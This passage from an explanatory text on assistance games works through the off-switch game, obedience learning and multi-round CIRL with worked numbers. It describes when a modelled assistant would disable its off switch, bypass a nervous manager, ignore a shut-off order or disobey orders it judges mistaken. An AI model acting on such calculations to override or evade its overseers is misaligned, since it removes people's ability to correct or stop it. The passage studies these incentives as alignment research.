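Pragmatic reading also needs both sides to settle on the same convention. Fisac and colleagues imagine a human with a red and a blue button, and a robot that can fetch a red or a blue object. The obvious convention is that the red button means the red object, but the opposite works just as well if both players expect it, and neither then has a reason to change. The paperclip game has a similar second equilibrium, in which a human who strongly prefers paperclips makes two staples and the assistant takes this as a request for 90 paperclips. This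 equilibrium earns about 68.3 on average instead of 69.27, but neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. People usually solve such problems by choosing whichever option stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point, and a machine would need to recognize the same focal points.

### When no human move can correct the assistant

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) shows that literal reading can fail badly even in a tiny game with no noise. A human and a robot are building a shape from four blocks and have already stacked one block on another. The human places the third block and the robot places the fourth. The shape is either wide, with both remaining blocks at the side of the stack, or tall, with one block on top and one at the side, placed in either order. Each correct placement earns 1 and each incorrect one loses 1.

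Suppose the human wants the wide shape, and let b be the probability that the robot gives to it at the start. She places her block at the side. A literal robot reasons that a person who wanted the wide shape would certainly do this, while a person who wanted the tall shape would do it half the time, since either placement would suit her. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the wide shape becomes

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

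If b is 0.25, this gives 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. The robot still assigns the tall shape a higher probability, so it puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she had placed her block on top, the robot would have been certain that she wanted the tall shape. For any b below 1/3, the probability of the wide shape stays under one half even after her most helpful move, so she cannot get the wide shape. Making her more rational doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes that she never makes a mistake.

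Lazarski and Fisac call this robot incorrigible, meaning that the human can't steer it towards her goal through her moves. This is a narrower sense than resisting correction or shutdown. The human in their setup can't speak, and the setup leaves out odd moves, such as putting a block down far away, which might make a robot lose confidence and stop.

A pragmatic robot escapes the trap. It starts by asking what the human would do if she were dealing with a literal robot that sometimes slips. After a block at the side, the literal robot is unsure which shape she wants, so it has a fair chance of placing the last block at the side too. After a block on top, it is certain that she wants the tall shape, so it rarely puts another on top. With b at 0.25 and a moderate rate of slips, the chances are about 40% and 12%. Her expected rewards are then:

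| She wants | She places her block at the side | She places her block on top |
|---|---|---|
| The wide shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| The tall shape | 1.20 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the wide shape should choose the side, and someone who wants the tall shape should now choose the top, although she would be indifferent if she were working alone. The pragmatic robot works this out, so it treats a block at the side as a definite request for the wide shape, whatever it believed beforehand.

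If the imagined literal robot never erred and b were below 1/3, it would build the tall shape whatever the human did. Her two moves would then be worth the same to her under either goal, so the pragmatic robot could learn nothing from her choice. The more reliable the imagined robot is, the smaller the difference in value between her two moves, and the more precisely she has to choose for her move to reveal her goal.

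Lazarski and Fisac give general conditions under which one human action is enough to settle the goal:

- Each possible goal has a best teaching action, or several, that would not be best under any other goal.
- Signalling costs nothing, so that after the signal the pair can do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start.
- The human is fully rational, the limit in which β falls to 0.

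When these conditions hold, a single round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies for the whole game, and the computation grows only in proportion to the number of goals and actions. But the conditions are demanding. The human needs at least as many distinct actions as she has possible goals, and the paperclip game has infinitely many values of θ but only three human actions. That game also fails because the human gives up reward to send her signal, losing 0.02 at θ = 0.49. In Malik and colleagues' cooking game, a human who wants a sandwich sometimes signals it by standing idle for a turn instead of preparing food.

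### When people are not teaching

Pragmatic reading works well if the human is teaching. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked what happens if the assistant is wrong about whether the human is teaching. They proved that reading a teacher literally does at least as well as reading someone who isn't teaching as though she were.

The proof combines two comparisons. With a literal assistant, a human who teaches does at least as well as one who ignores the assistant, because otherwise teaching would not be worthwhile. If the human ignores the assistant, literal reading is by definition the best response to her, so pragmatic reading can't beat it. A human who teaches a literal assistant therefore does at least as well as one who ignores a pragmatic assistant.

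The block game shows the size of the risk. If b is 0.25 and correctly describes how often people want the wide shape, the pair completes the right shape this often:

| | Human ignores the robot's need to learn | Human teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 75% | 75% |
| Pragmatic robot | 62.5% | 100% |

The literal robot always builds the tall shape, which is right three times in four. The pragmatic robot fails when a person who wants the tall shape happens to put her block at the side, because it mistakes her arbitrary choice for a message.

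Milli and Dragan also tested the two readings on data from an earlier experiment, in which 60 people crossed a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or took away two points, and a program had to work out which were safe from the person's route. Some people were told only to score points, while others knew that a learner would see their route and that the learner's score would add to their own bonus. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic program did worse with people who weren't trying to teach than the literal program did with people who were. More surprisingly, the pragmatic program did no better than the literal one even with people who were trying to teach.

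One reason was that people taught in different ways and to different degrees. The standard model of teaching fitted only 70% of the teaching group better than the model of someone acting alone. But in simulations this lowered the pragmatic program's accuracy by only about ten percentage points, which would still have left it ahead. Milli and Dragan concluded that real teachers also depart from the model in unidentified ways, and that pragmatic reading is more sensitive to these departures. Giving the program a model that predicted people's routes better didn't help, because predicting what people do and inferring what they want are different tasks. Milli and Dragan suggested making machines that are easier to teach, which may mean simpler ones.

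Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more readily to what the human does, regardless of how accurate its model of her is, and so gives her more control over the outcome. In the block game, this is true for someone who knows the convention, because she can always get the shape she wants, but someone who doesn't know it may be worse off than with the literal robot.

Either robot might do better if it could ask the human which shape she wants and get a truthful answer. After she places a block at the side, the literal robot with b at 0.25 expects 1.2 from placing the last block on top, and would expect 2 if it knew her goal. It should ask if the penalty for asking is less than 0.8, and it would then build the right shape every time, whether or not she was teaching. The pragmatic robot is certain that she wants the wide shape, so it sees no value in asking, even when she put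 the block at the side for no particular reason.

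## The off-switch game

In the block game, the human can steer the robot only by choosing where to put her own block, and she has no way to stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, presented at an AI conference in 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the human an off switch and the assistant a way to disable it, then ask whether the assistant would want to.

People have long assumed that they could simply switch a machine off. In a 1951 radio lecture, Alan Turing imagined keeping intelligent machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Some later writers added that a machine would have no reason to resist unless someone had programmed it to preserve itself. In a podcast interview (Filan 2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell said that Russell kept hearing this point about the off switch from AI researchers. "The Off-Switch Game" was partly meant to show them that a machine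 with a task to finish, such as fetching coffee, has a reason to stay on. Hadfield-Menell didn't think the paper had persuaded many of them, mostly because they had moved on to other concerns.

### The moves and the payoffs

Suppose the manager's assistant is considering deleting the folder of old project files. Let U be what the deletion is worth to her. She knows U, though she couldn't have written down in advance a rule that gives the right value for every folder. The assistant has only a probability for each possible value. It moves first and has three choices:

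- It can act, which means deleting the folder without giving her a chance to intervene. Disabling an off switch counts as acting, and so does deleting the files at three in the morning.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can wait, which means telling her what it proposes to do and leaving the decision to her. She then either allows the deletion or stops it by switching the assistant off.

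The two players share these payoffs:

| The assistant | She would stop it | She would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | 0 | U |
| Acts | U | U |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

Her decision affects the result only in the top row. Filan pointed out that newcomers find this odd, since they expect the human to switch the machine off whether or not it agrees. Hadfield-Menell answered that the game is meant to measure a machine's incentive to accept oversight, which requires giving the machine the option of avoiding it. A sufficiently capable machine might have that option in reality, for instance if it could keep people away from the switch.

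Like the Prisoner's Dilemma, the game is a deliberately simple model of many more complicated situations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that, at the extreme, the two players could represent the human race and all its AI systems. The game has one round and one human, and there is no penalty for disabling the switch.

The assistant's choice depends on how it expects her to decide. Let π(U) be the probability that she allows the deletion when it is worth U to her, and let E stand for an average over the assistant's probabilities for U. Waiting is then worth E[π(U)U]. Without her, the assistant would either act or switch itself off, whichever is better on average. The difference is the incentive to wait:

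Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0).

If Δ is positive, the assistant waits. If Δ is negative, it decides without her, acting if E[U] is above 0 and switching itself off if E[U] is below 0.

### When the human never errs

A perfectly rational human allows the deletion whenever U is 0 or more and stops it whenever U is negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is then never negative, and that it is positive whenever the assistant thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The proof needs only a few steps:

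1. Take any possible value of U. If the assistant waits, the result is U when U is positive and 0 when U is negative. In other words, the result is the larger of U and 0.
2. The larger of U and 0 is at least as big as U, so waiting does at least as well as acting. It is also at least as big as 0, so waiting does at least as well as switching off.
3. This is true for every possible value of U, so it is also true on average, whatever probabilities the assistant assigns. Δ therefore can't be negative.
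4. If U might be negative, waiting is strictly better than acting, because she would prevent the harm. If U might be positive, waiting is strictly better than switching off, because she would let the good action go ahead. If both are possible, waiting beats both alternatives and Δ is positive.

Russell had given the argument in words in 2016, writing in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* that the robot "actually benefits from being switched off". The proof also shows how large the benefit is. Compared with acting, waiting avoids an expected harm equal to the probability that U is negative times the average harm when it is. Compared with switching off, waiting gains an expected benefit equal to the probability that U is positive times the average benefit when it is. Δ is the smaller of these two amounts. For the folder, with an 80% chance of +10 and a 20% chance of −30,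 the amounts are 6 and 8, so Δ is 6, the same as the value of a truthful answer to a question about the folder.

An assistant can benefit from asking even when it has no serious doubts. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example of Russell's in which an assistant called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob proposes the booking, Alice accepts 60% of the time and gains 30 on average when she does, so waiting is worth 18 and Δ, the gain from waiting, is 8. If the range instead runs from −10 to 90, Rob is 90% sure she would like the hotel. Booking at once is then worth 40 and waiting is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob should still wait, but the gain is only 0.5.

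Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their reasoning as "exactly analogous" to Good's theorem that free information never lowers expected utility. Neth points out that the agent in Good's theorem can still do what it likes after getting the information, whereas an assistant that waits in the off-switch game has given up the choice, so it can't delete the folder after the human says "no". This makes no difference when the human is rational, because an assistant that shares her reward would agree with every "no" she gave. If she sometimes says "no" by mistake, the difference can matter, since an assistant might want to hear her opinion but not be bound by it.

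### How doubt changes the incentive

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Its mean, μ, is the assistant's best estimate of what the action is worth, and its standard deviation, σ, measures how unsure the assistant is. Suppose μ is 1, so the assistant would act if it had to decide alone. With a rational human, Δ is the chance that the action is harmful multiplied by the average harm when it is:

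| Best estimate (μ) | Standard deviation (σ) | Chance that the action is harmful | Average harm if it is | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 31% | 1.28 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 16% | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.19 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 2 | 6.7% | 0.88 | 0.06 |

When the standard deviation falls from 2 to 0.5, Δ falls to about 0.004, roughly a hundredth of its former size, because harm is both less likely and milder. Raising the best estimate from 1 to 3 also lowers Δ, because more of the curve lies above 0. Even a Δ of 0.004 makes the assistant wait, but only because the game has no penalty for taking up the human's time.

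The results are the same if the best estimate is −1 instead of 1. The assistant would switch itself off if it had to decide alone, and the gain from waiting comes from the 31% chance that she would have wanted the action. So, by the theorem, the assistant has reason to mention plans it expects her to reject, as well as to check the plans it likes.

### When the assistant has no doubt

An assistant that is certain of U behaves very differently. Suppose it is sure that deleting the folder is worth 10. Acting gives 10 and waiting gives 10π, where π is the chance that she allows it, so

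Δ = 10π − 10 = −10(1 − π).

This is negative unless π is exactly 1. If the assistant is sure that the deletion is worth −30, switching itself off gives 0 and waiting gives −30π, which is negative unless π is exactly 0. An assistant that is certain of the action's value therefore waits only if the human is certain to make the right choice. Even then Δ is 0, so the assistant gains nothing by waiting.

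Russell's coffee-fetching assistant, for example, is certain that the coffee is worth 1. If the human switches it off with probability p, its Δ is −p, so it gains p by pressing the button that disables her.

The assistant can be certain and still be wrong. The manager may need the folder, but an assistant that is sure she doesn't will treat her "no" as a mistake and try to prevent it, because it believes that disabling the switch helps her.

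A designer can make a machine accept an off switch without making it uncertain of its objective, for example by rewarding it for shutting down when told to. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) lists several other proposals, including adjusting the machine's rewards so that it is indifferent to human interference, preventing it from ever learning that people could shut it down, and making it prefer to be off. Russell's approach is attractive because the assistant accepts the switch for the same reason it does its job, to get the human what she wants.

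### Why the human can't be like lightning

Uncertainty gives the assistant a reason to wait only because the manager's decision depends on U. If a faulty power line cut the assistant off 30% of the time, whatever it was doing, the assistant should repair the line or buy a backup battery, because a power cut is no evidence about whether the manager needs the folder.

An assistant that models the manager as another source of power cuts, or as the coin toss discussed earlier, will protect itself from her in the same way. In general, if she allows the action with a fixed probability p regardless of its value, waiting is worth pE[U]. This lies between 0 and E[U], so waiting is never worth more than the better of acting and switching off, and it can be worth the same only when p is 0 or 1 or E[U] is 0.

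In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues looked for a way to alter an agent's reward so that it would let people switch it off but otherwise behave as before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see a similar limit in this work, which they say at best made the agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the main difference is that the earlier model has no human from whom the agent could learn what is valuable. In the off-switch game, the assistant has a reason to keep the switch because the human tends to use it when the action is bad.

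### When the human makes mistakes

Real people are neither perfectly rational nor as random as lightning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a noisily rational human, as Fisac and colleagues do. She allows an action worth U with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where β is again the amount of noise. At β = 1, she allows an action worth 1 about 73% of the time and an action worth 4 about 98% of the time. She allows an action worth −4 only 2% of the time.

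If the assistant's belief about U is normal, the incentive to wait becomes

Δ = σ² E[dπ/dU] − |μ| Pr(correction).

Each part of the formula has a plain meaning:

- σ² is the variance of the assistant's belief, which is the square of the standard deviation. It measures how much the assistant has to learn.
- dπ/dU is how quickly her chance of allowing the action rises as the action becomes more valuable to her. E[dπ/dU] averages this over the assistant's belief, and so measures how well her decisions track what she wants.
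- |μ| is the size of the assistant's best estimate, ignoring its sign. It is what the assistant expects to lose if someone overrules it for no reason.
- Pr(correction) is the probability that she overrules what the assistant would have done alone. If μ is positive, this is the chance that she stops it. If μ is negative, it is the chance that she tells it to go ahead.

|μ| Pr(correction) is the expected utility her interventions would lose if they were independent of U, and σ² E[dπ/dU] is the expected utility they gain because they depend on U.

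The formula follows from a standard fact about normal distributions, which is that E[U π(U)] = μE[π(U)] + σ² E[dπ/dU]. If μ is positive, subtracting μ, the value of acting, leaves σ² E[dπ/dU] − μ(1 − E[π(U)]), and 1 − E[π(U)] is the chance that she stops the assistant. With μ = 1, the formula gives these results:

| Standard deviation (σ) | Human | σ² E[dπ/dU] | \|μ\| Pr(correction) | Δ | The assistant |
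|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Never errs | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Waits |
| 2 | Noisy, β = 1 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.21 | Waits |
| 2 | Tosses a coin | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | Acts |
| 0.5 | Never errs | 0.027 | 0.023 | 0.004 | Waits |
| 0.5 | Noisy, β = 1 | 0.05 | 0.28 | −0.23 | Acts |
| 0.5 | Tosses a coin | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | Acts |

The assistant should defer to the same noisy human when the standard deviation is 2 but not when it is 0.5. At 0.5, the action is harmful only 2.3% of the time, but she would stop it 28% of the time, so most of her corrections would be mistakes. Deferring to someone who makes errors is still worthwhile if those errors lose less value than the assistant would lose by acting on its own uncertain judgment.

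A human who is too predictable is also of little use. If a manager rejects every proposal, good or bad, dπ/dU is 0 and the assistant learns nothing about a proposal's value from her "no". If she tends to favor worse proposals over better ones, so that E[dπ/dU] is negative, the assistant never gains by waiting for her decision.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone to offer the child a big red off switch. The car is very sure that it should drive safely to the school, and the toddler could neither understand a fault in its driving nor respond sensibly to one. Suppose the trip is worth 10, with a standard deviation of 1, and the child would press the button half the time regardless of how the car was driving. Then σ² E[dπ/dU] is 0, |μ| Pr(correction) is 5, and Δ is −5. The problem is the child's limited reasoning,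 and they add that the argument clearly wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability. The argument also doesn't rule out giving a switch to a parent who follows the trip by video, since a parent would probably use it when something had gone wrong.

Refusing to defer to the toddler is sensible, but the car bases that decision on its own estimates of the trip's value and the passenger's judgement. An assistant that wrongly judged the office manager to be as erratic as a toddler would bypass her by the same calculation, and its confidence in the deletion would further reduce its incentive to defer.

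Wängberg and colleagues later extended the calculation to any belief about U and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats the assistant's move as a signal to the human and reaches similar results. The assistant never disables the switch if the human is fully rational, and if her rationality is limited, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

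### The designer's trade-off

If doubt makes an assistant easier to stop, a cautious designer might try to make it as doubtful as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined the drawbacks of doing this by imagining a firm that sells assistants to customers it has never met. The designer knows from market research how much customers value an action on average and how widely they differ. Each assistant also gets a noisy hint about what its customer wants. The designer can make the assistant more doubtful by programming it to treat these hints as less reliable than they are.

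Suppose customers value merging duplicate folders at 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 4, and archiving old files at 4 on average. One customer's clicks suggest that merging is worth 10 to her. If such hints have errors with a standard deviation of 2, Bayes' rule gives the hint a weight of 16/(16 + 4) = 0.8. The assistant then estimates the value of merging at 2 + 0.8 × (10 − 2) = 8.4 and proposes it. If the designer has told the assistant that the standard deviation of the errors is 12, the weight is only 16/(16 + 144) = 0.1 and the estimate is 2.8, so the assistant proposes archiving. The customer can stop it, but in this game she can't make it merge the folders instead.

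The extra doubt raises the standard deviation of the assistant's belief about merging from about 1.8 to about 3.8, which strengthens the incentive to wait, as the designer wanted. But this customer gets an assistant that asks permission for the wrong things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an assistant was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Adding more doubt kept raising Δ but eventually lowered the value of the assistant's work, and the loss was greater when the assistant had more actions to choose from.

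The opposite mistake makes the assistant hard to correct. If the designer tells it that hints are almost exact, it will be nearly certain that merging is worth 10. Then, if the customer is even slightly prone to error, it will merge without asking, even when she has clicked on the wrong folder.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should represent the assistant's uncertainty accurately. This is good advice but hard to follow, because the designer has to know how unsure the assistant should be about an objective that nobody has managed to write down. In 2021, Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the inference methods of the time couldn't track uncertainty about objectives well enough for systems advanced enough to pose a threat. He therefore did not claim that building current systems as solutions to assistance games would meaningfully reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe.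 He thought assistance games were more useful for showing which research mattered, and he gave high priority to estimating uncertainty about what people want.

Based on their results, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that making systems willing to be switched off will probably make them less valuable. A firm that competes on how much its assistant gets done would therefore be tempted to err towards making it more confident about its objective.

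### The human as the only source of information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge an important limitation of their game. The assistant can learn about U only by letting the human decide. If it had another source of information, such as the manager's old emails, it might disable the switch, read them, and then decide for itself whether to delete the folder.

With a rational human and only one action to consider, this plan could never beat waiting, because her decision produces the larger of U and 0. Even emails that revealed U exactly would only match it. But if she sometimes errs, and the emails are more reliable than she is, reading them could be worth more than waiting. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which examines when an AI would treat human override as a disadvantage, concludes that deference therefore depends on both how well calibrated the assistant is and where it can get its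 information.

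## When leaving the decision to the human stops paying

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an assistant never does worse by waiting for a person's decision when it proposes a single action once, asking has no drawback, and the person knows what the action is worth and never decides wrongly. But the office manager makes mistakes, the drive needs attention every week, each question interrupts her, and the assistant may know things about a folder that she doesn't. Any one of these differences can make the assistant do better without her, at least by its own calculation.

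### Managers who refuse too much or approve too much

A noisily rational human is as likely to stop a slightly good action as to allow a slightly bad one. Real managers often make one of these mistakes more than the other. Wängberg and colleagues allow for this with five numbers: the probability that the action is good for the human, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, the chance that she allows a good action, and the chance that she stops a bad one.

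Acting and waiting lead to different results only when she would say "no". Acting is therefore better when her mistaken refusals lose more than her correct refusals save:

P(good) × P(she stops it, if good) × gain > P(bad) × P(she stops it, if bad) × loss.

For the folder of old project files, which has an 80% chance of being worth +10 to delete and a 20% chance of being worth −30, three managers would fare as follows:

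| Manager | Allows a good deletion | Stops a bad one | Lost by mistaken refusals | Saved by correct refusals | The assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 90% | 0.8 | 5.4 | Waits |
| Nervous | 20% | 100% | 6.4 | 6.0 | Acts |
| Careless | 100% | 10% | 0 | 0.6 | Waits |

The assistant bypasses the nervous manager, who would never let it delete something she needs, and keeps consulting the careless one, who hardly reads its messages. If the folder is as likely to be needed as not, the assistant does the opposite, because it would switch itself off if it had to decide alone. It therefore gains from the nervous manager's rare approvals and has good reason to avoid the careless manager's frequent ones.

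The five numbers are enough to calculate the value of her decisions only if her chance of a mistake doesn't depend on how much is at stake. Suppose that good deletions are worth either 1 or 19, equally often, and that she allows all the valuable ones and half of the trivial ones. She allows 75% of good deletions, so calculating from the five numbers gives her decisions on them an average value of 0.75 × 10 = 7.5. The correct average is 9.75, because the only good deletions she blocks are trivial ones.

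Game theory assumes rational players, so Wängberg and colleagues model a human who makes mistakes as a rational player who, with some probability, wants the opposite of what is good for her. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* calls this setting artificial and objects that the assistant never learns the human's preferences. The assistant starts with a belief about U and doesn't update it before she decides.

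### Learning from her orders

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied an assistant that learns. At each step the human orders an action, and the assistant decides whether to carry it out or do something else. The reward is a weighted sum of the action's features, such as how much space it frees or how easy it makes files to find. The assistant learns about the weights, θ, only from the human's orders.

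"Should Robots be Obedient?" compares an assistant that follows every order with one that estimates the person's preferences, θ, from all the orders so far and takes the best action under that estimate. The paper calls the second assistant's expected extra reward the autonomy advantage. An assistant can gain this advantage only by sometimes disobeying, because one that always obeys does exactly as well as the person giving the orders.

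The best possible assistant acts on the average of θ under its current beliefs. Milli and colleagues prove that its autonomy advantage is never negative and that it obeys every order if and only if the human is rational. An order from a rational human rules out every θ under which another action would have been better. The ordered action is therefore best under every remaining θ, and so also on average, which leaves the assistant no reason to depart from it. When the human sometimes errs, an order no longer rules out any θ for certain, so a long record of orders can outweigh the latest one.

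Suppose that loose files pile up on the drive every week, and that the manager wants them either sorted or deleted. The assistant starts with no idea which. Each week she orders one or the other, and she sometimes says the wrong thing. The right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and the assistant does whatever most of her orders so far have asked for:

| Orders so far | Follows the latest order, if she errs 20% of the time | Autonomy advantage | Follows the latest order, if she errs 30% of the time | Autonomy advantage |
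|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | 84% | 0.10 | 79% | 0.08 |
| 5 | 81% | 0.14 | 75% | 0.14 |
| Very many | 80% | 0.20 | 70% | 0.30 |

Milli and colleagues prove that any assistant whose estimate of θ settles on the truth will, in the long run, follow a person's order only when the order is right. As the table shows, the assistant eventually gains more by disobeying a less reliable person, but the gain takes longer to arrive because her orders are weaker evidence about θ.

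A simulation with ten possible actions, ten features and a noise level β of 2 showed the same pattern. The weights θ and the features were drawn at random from bell curves, and the assistant used the maximum-likelihood estimate, the θ that made the human's orders so far most probable. It soon earned more reward than an assistant that always obeyed. It obeyed less as it learned, until it followed her orders only when they were the best ones.

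This is good for the manager as long as θ stays the same, which the model assumes. Suppose she has asked for sorting twenty more times than for deletion, and then the firm runs short of disk space and she now wants the files deleted. The assistant will treat her new orders as slips, and she will have to repeat them about twenty times before it starts deleting the files.

### What the assistant leaves out of its picture of her

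An assistant that weighs its user's orders against its own beliefs can disobey from the first order. Suppose it starts out 90% sure that she wants her files sorted rather than deleted, and she gives the wrong order 20% of the time. If her first order is to delete them, the odds that she wants them sorted fall from 9:1 to 2.25:1, and the best possible assistant sorts them anyway. If it believed she erred only 5% of the time, the odds would fall to about 0.5:1 and it would delete them. Its choice depends on how reliable it thinks she is, and it could easily be wrong about that.

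The maximum-likelihood assistant ignores its prior, so it deletes the files in both cases. Milli and colleagues prove that if any assistant that acts on an estimate of θ would obey the first order, this one does too, and that a wrong belief about her noise level never changes what it does. In this respect, this approximation is safer than the ideal assistant, although it uses less information.

An assistant of this kind obeys an order only if the order is the best action under some θ it can represent. Suppose the manager can have all the loose files sorted, half of them or none, and sorting half scores midway between the other two on every feature. Sorting everything is then best under any weights that favour sorting, and sorting nothing is best under any that oppose it. If she orders half, the assistant concludes that she has made a mistake and does not obey. She may want to check the first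 half before the assistant sorts the rest, but none of its features capture that preference.

Milli and colleagues tested what happens when the assistant has too few or too many features for modeling the human's preferences. An assistant with missing features obeyed less than it should have, and its autonomy advantage could become negative, meaning the human would have been better off with an assistant that always obeyed. An assistant with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than one with the correct features and still eventually reached the largest possible advantage. This is probably because an assistant with more features can find weights that justify more of the human's orders. If a manager has had every large, old folder deleted but orders the assistant to keep one because of a lawsuit, an assistant that knows only the size and age of files will treat the order as a mistake, while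 a feature for legal matters would let it make sense of the order.

They also proposed a way for the assistant to detect missing features. It obeys the first ten orders regardless, and for each one it checks whether an assistant that had heard only that order would have chosen to follow it. A maximum-likelihood assistant with the right features almost always would, so if the check often fails, features are probably missing and the assistant keeps obeying. In the simulation, this assistant did better than the ordinary one when features were missing and equally well when none were.

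All of this evidence comes from artificial tasks with randomly drawn features and a human whose errors follow the assumed pattern. The theorem on the rational human assumes less, and it limits the claim that a clever AI would ask and listen. If people make mistakes, an assistant that gets better at learning what they want will obey them less. Milli and colleagues accept this as a long-term aim, because a perfectly informed assistant that knows when to disobey serves people better. Until the models are good, they want assistants to err on the side of obedience.

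### Many rounds and a price on every question

The off-switch game ends after one decision, so an assistant that lets the human switch it off gives up only the action it proposed. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) extends the game to many rounds. Its example has 100 rounds and two actions, one worth −1 each time and the other worth +1. The assistant proposes the bad action in the first round, and the human tells it to shut off. The assistant learns that this action is worth 0 or less, but it learns nothing about the other one. If it stays idle for the rest of the round and proposes the other action in the next, it can get a total of 99. If it shuts off, it gets 0, so the optimal assistant ignores the order.

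The human would approve of this, since she also gets the 99. But she had only two replies, "go ahead" and "shut off", and the assistant read the second as "not that". Freedman and Gleave add a third reply, "wait", which lets her reject the proposal without ending the game. A human who can say "wait" but says "shut off" is telling the assistant that nothing else it could propose is worth having, so the assistant has no reason to stay on.

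This repair fails if the manager can say "shut off" by mistake. Suppose a weekly job is worth +1 a round if she wants it and −3 if she doesn't, the assistant is 80% sure she wants it, and she answers correctly 90% of the time. After she says "shut off", the assistant is only 31% sure she wants the job, so it won't do the job against her word. But it would do better to stay on than to switch off if it can ask again without penalty. By doing the job only if she then says yes, it can expect to gain about 0.07 a round, or about 7 over the remaining 99 rounds.

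Freedman and Gleave expect humans to make more errors as plans get longer, because a plan with many steps is harder to judge than a single action. They suggest asking the human to approve only small steps that she can judge reliably. The number of questions then grows with the length of the job, which is harmless only if answering them takes no time or effort.

If each question carries a penalty, the assistant waits only when the incentive to wait exceeds that penalty. Even with a human who never errs, an assistant whose best estimate of an action's value is 1 would accept a penalty of 0.1 if the standard deviation of the estimate is 2, but not if it is 1. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether it should shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. It would never do anything its owner disliked, but it would be useless. The two remedies therefore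 conflict, because small steps keep the human's judgement reliable but add more to the total penalty than large ones.

An assistant that takes into account the burden of its questions will consult her less often, but that alone doesn't make it resist her. The off-switch game doesn't separate the two behaviors, because it counts both deleting a folder without asking and disabling the switch as "acting". An assistant that skips the question to save her time has no reason to disable the switch, and Freedman and Gleave point out that it would still shut off if told to. They describe most of the failures in their examples as mild, since an assistant that refuses to shut off usually waits for more information and rarely goes ahead with the plan she rejected. In the discussion below the post, Gleave added that he wasn't convinced strict corrigibility was desirable. He would rather have an assistant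 that asks only when it is uncertain, provided that its uncertainty is well calibrated.

One reader replied to Freedman and Gleave that they had emphasized the wrong problem. A human's errors do little harm if the assistant knows exactly how she errs, because it then disobeys only when disobeying helps her. The harm comes when its model of her errors is wrong. The reader also doubted that people can safely judge small steps, since nobody could tell from the individual bits an AI sends over a network what the whole transmission would do. Both objections are sound, and the first agrees with what Milli and colleagues found about missing features.

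### An assistant that doesn't trust its own learning

Even with one round, no penalty for asking and a reliable human, the theorem relies on three assumptions about the assistant that Neth identifies. It must maximise expected utility, be certain it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and have perfect access to what people actually prefer. He argues that without the first two, an assistant might not value learning, and that without the third, it might value learning but not expect to learn the right thing from us.

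An assistant could rank its options by their worst possible result instead of by expected utility. If the manager never errs, this assistant loses nothing by waiting for her decision, because she will stop any harmful deletion. If she is right 90% of the time, waiting for her decision on the folder is still best on average, but it could end in a loss of 30, while switching off can't end in any loss. The assistant therefore switches itself off without mentioning the folder. That is harmless here, but it takes the decision away from her.

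Good's theorem assumes that the assistant updates correctly on what she tells it, so it does not cover cases where the assistant might misunderstand her. Suppose it asks about the folder, she answers truthfully, and it has a chance q of misunderstanding her answer. Asking is then worth 8 − 14q, compared with 2 for deleting without asking, so it should ask only if q is below 43%. Few assistants would estimate their own chance of error to be that high. But if it is already 99% sure that she wants the folder gone, asking is worth 9.9 − 10.2q, compared with 9.6 for deleting, and a 3% chance of misunderstanding her is enough to make asking the worse choice.

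Perfect access to her preferences is the least realistic of the three assumptions. The assistant sees her decision, which may not reflect what she wants. She might approve the deletion because she misread the folder's name, or because her boss was watching. If the assistant believes that her decisions don't always match what is good for her, it is no longer certain that waiting leads to the better of the two outcomes.

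Neth claims only that uncertainty about human preferences doesn't guarantee that AI systems will allow themselves to be switched off, not that they will resist. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI agents can sensibly be described as following decision rules. Nothing in the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility. This weakens the theorem as much as the objections to it, because the theorem is proved only for systems that follow such a rule.

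### When each knows something the other doesn't

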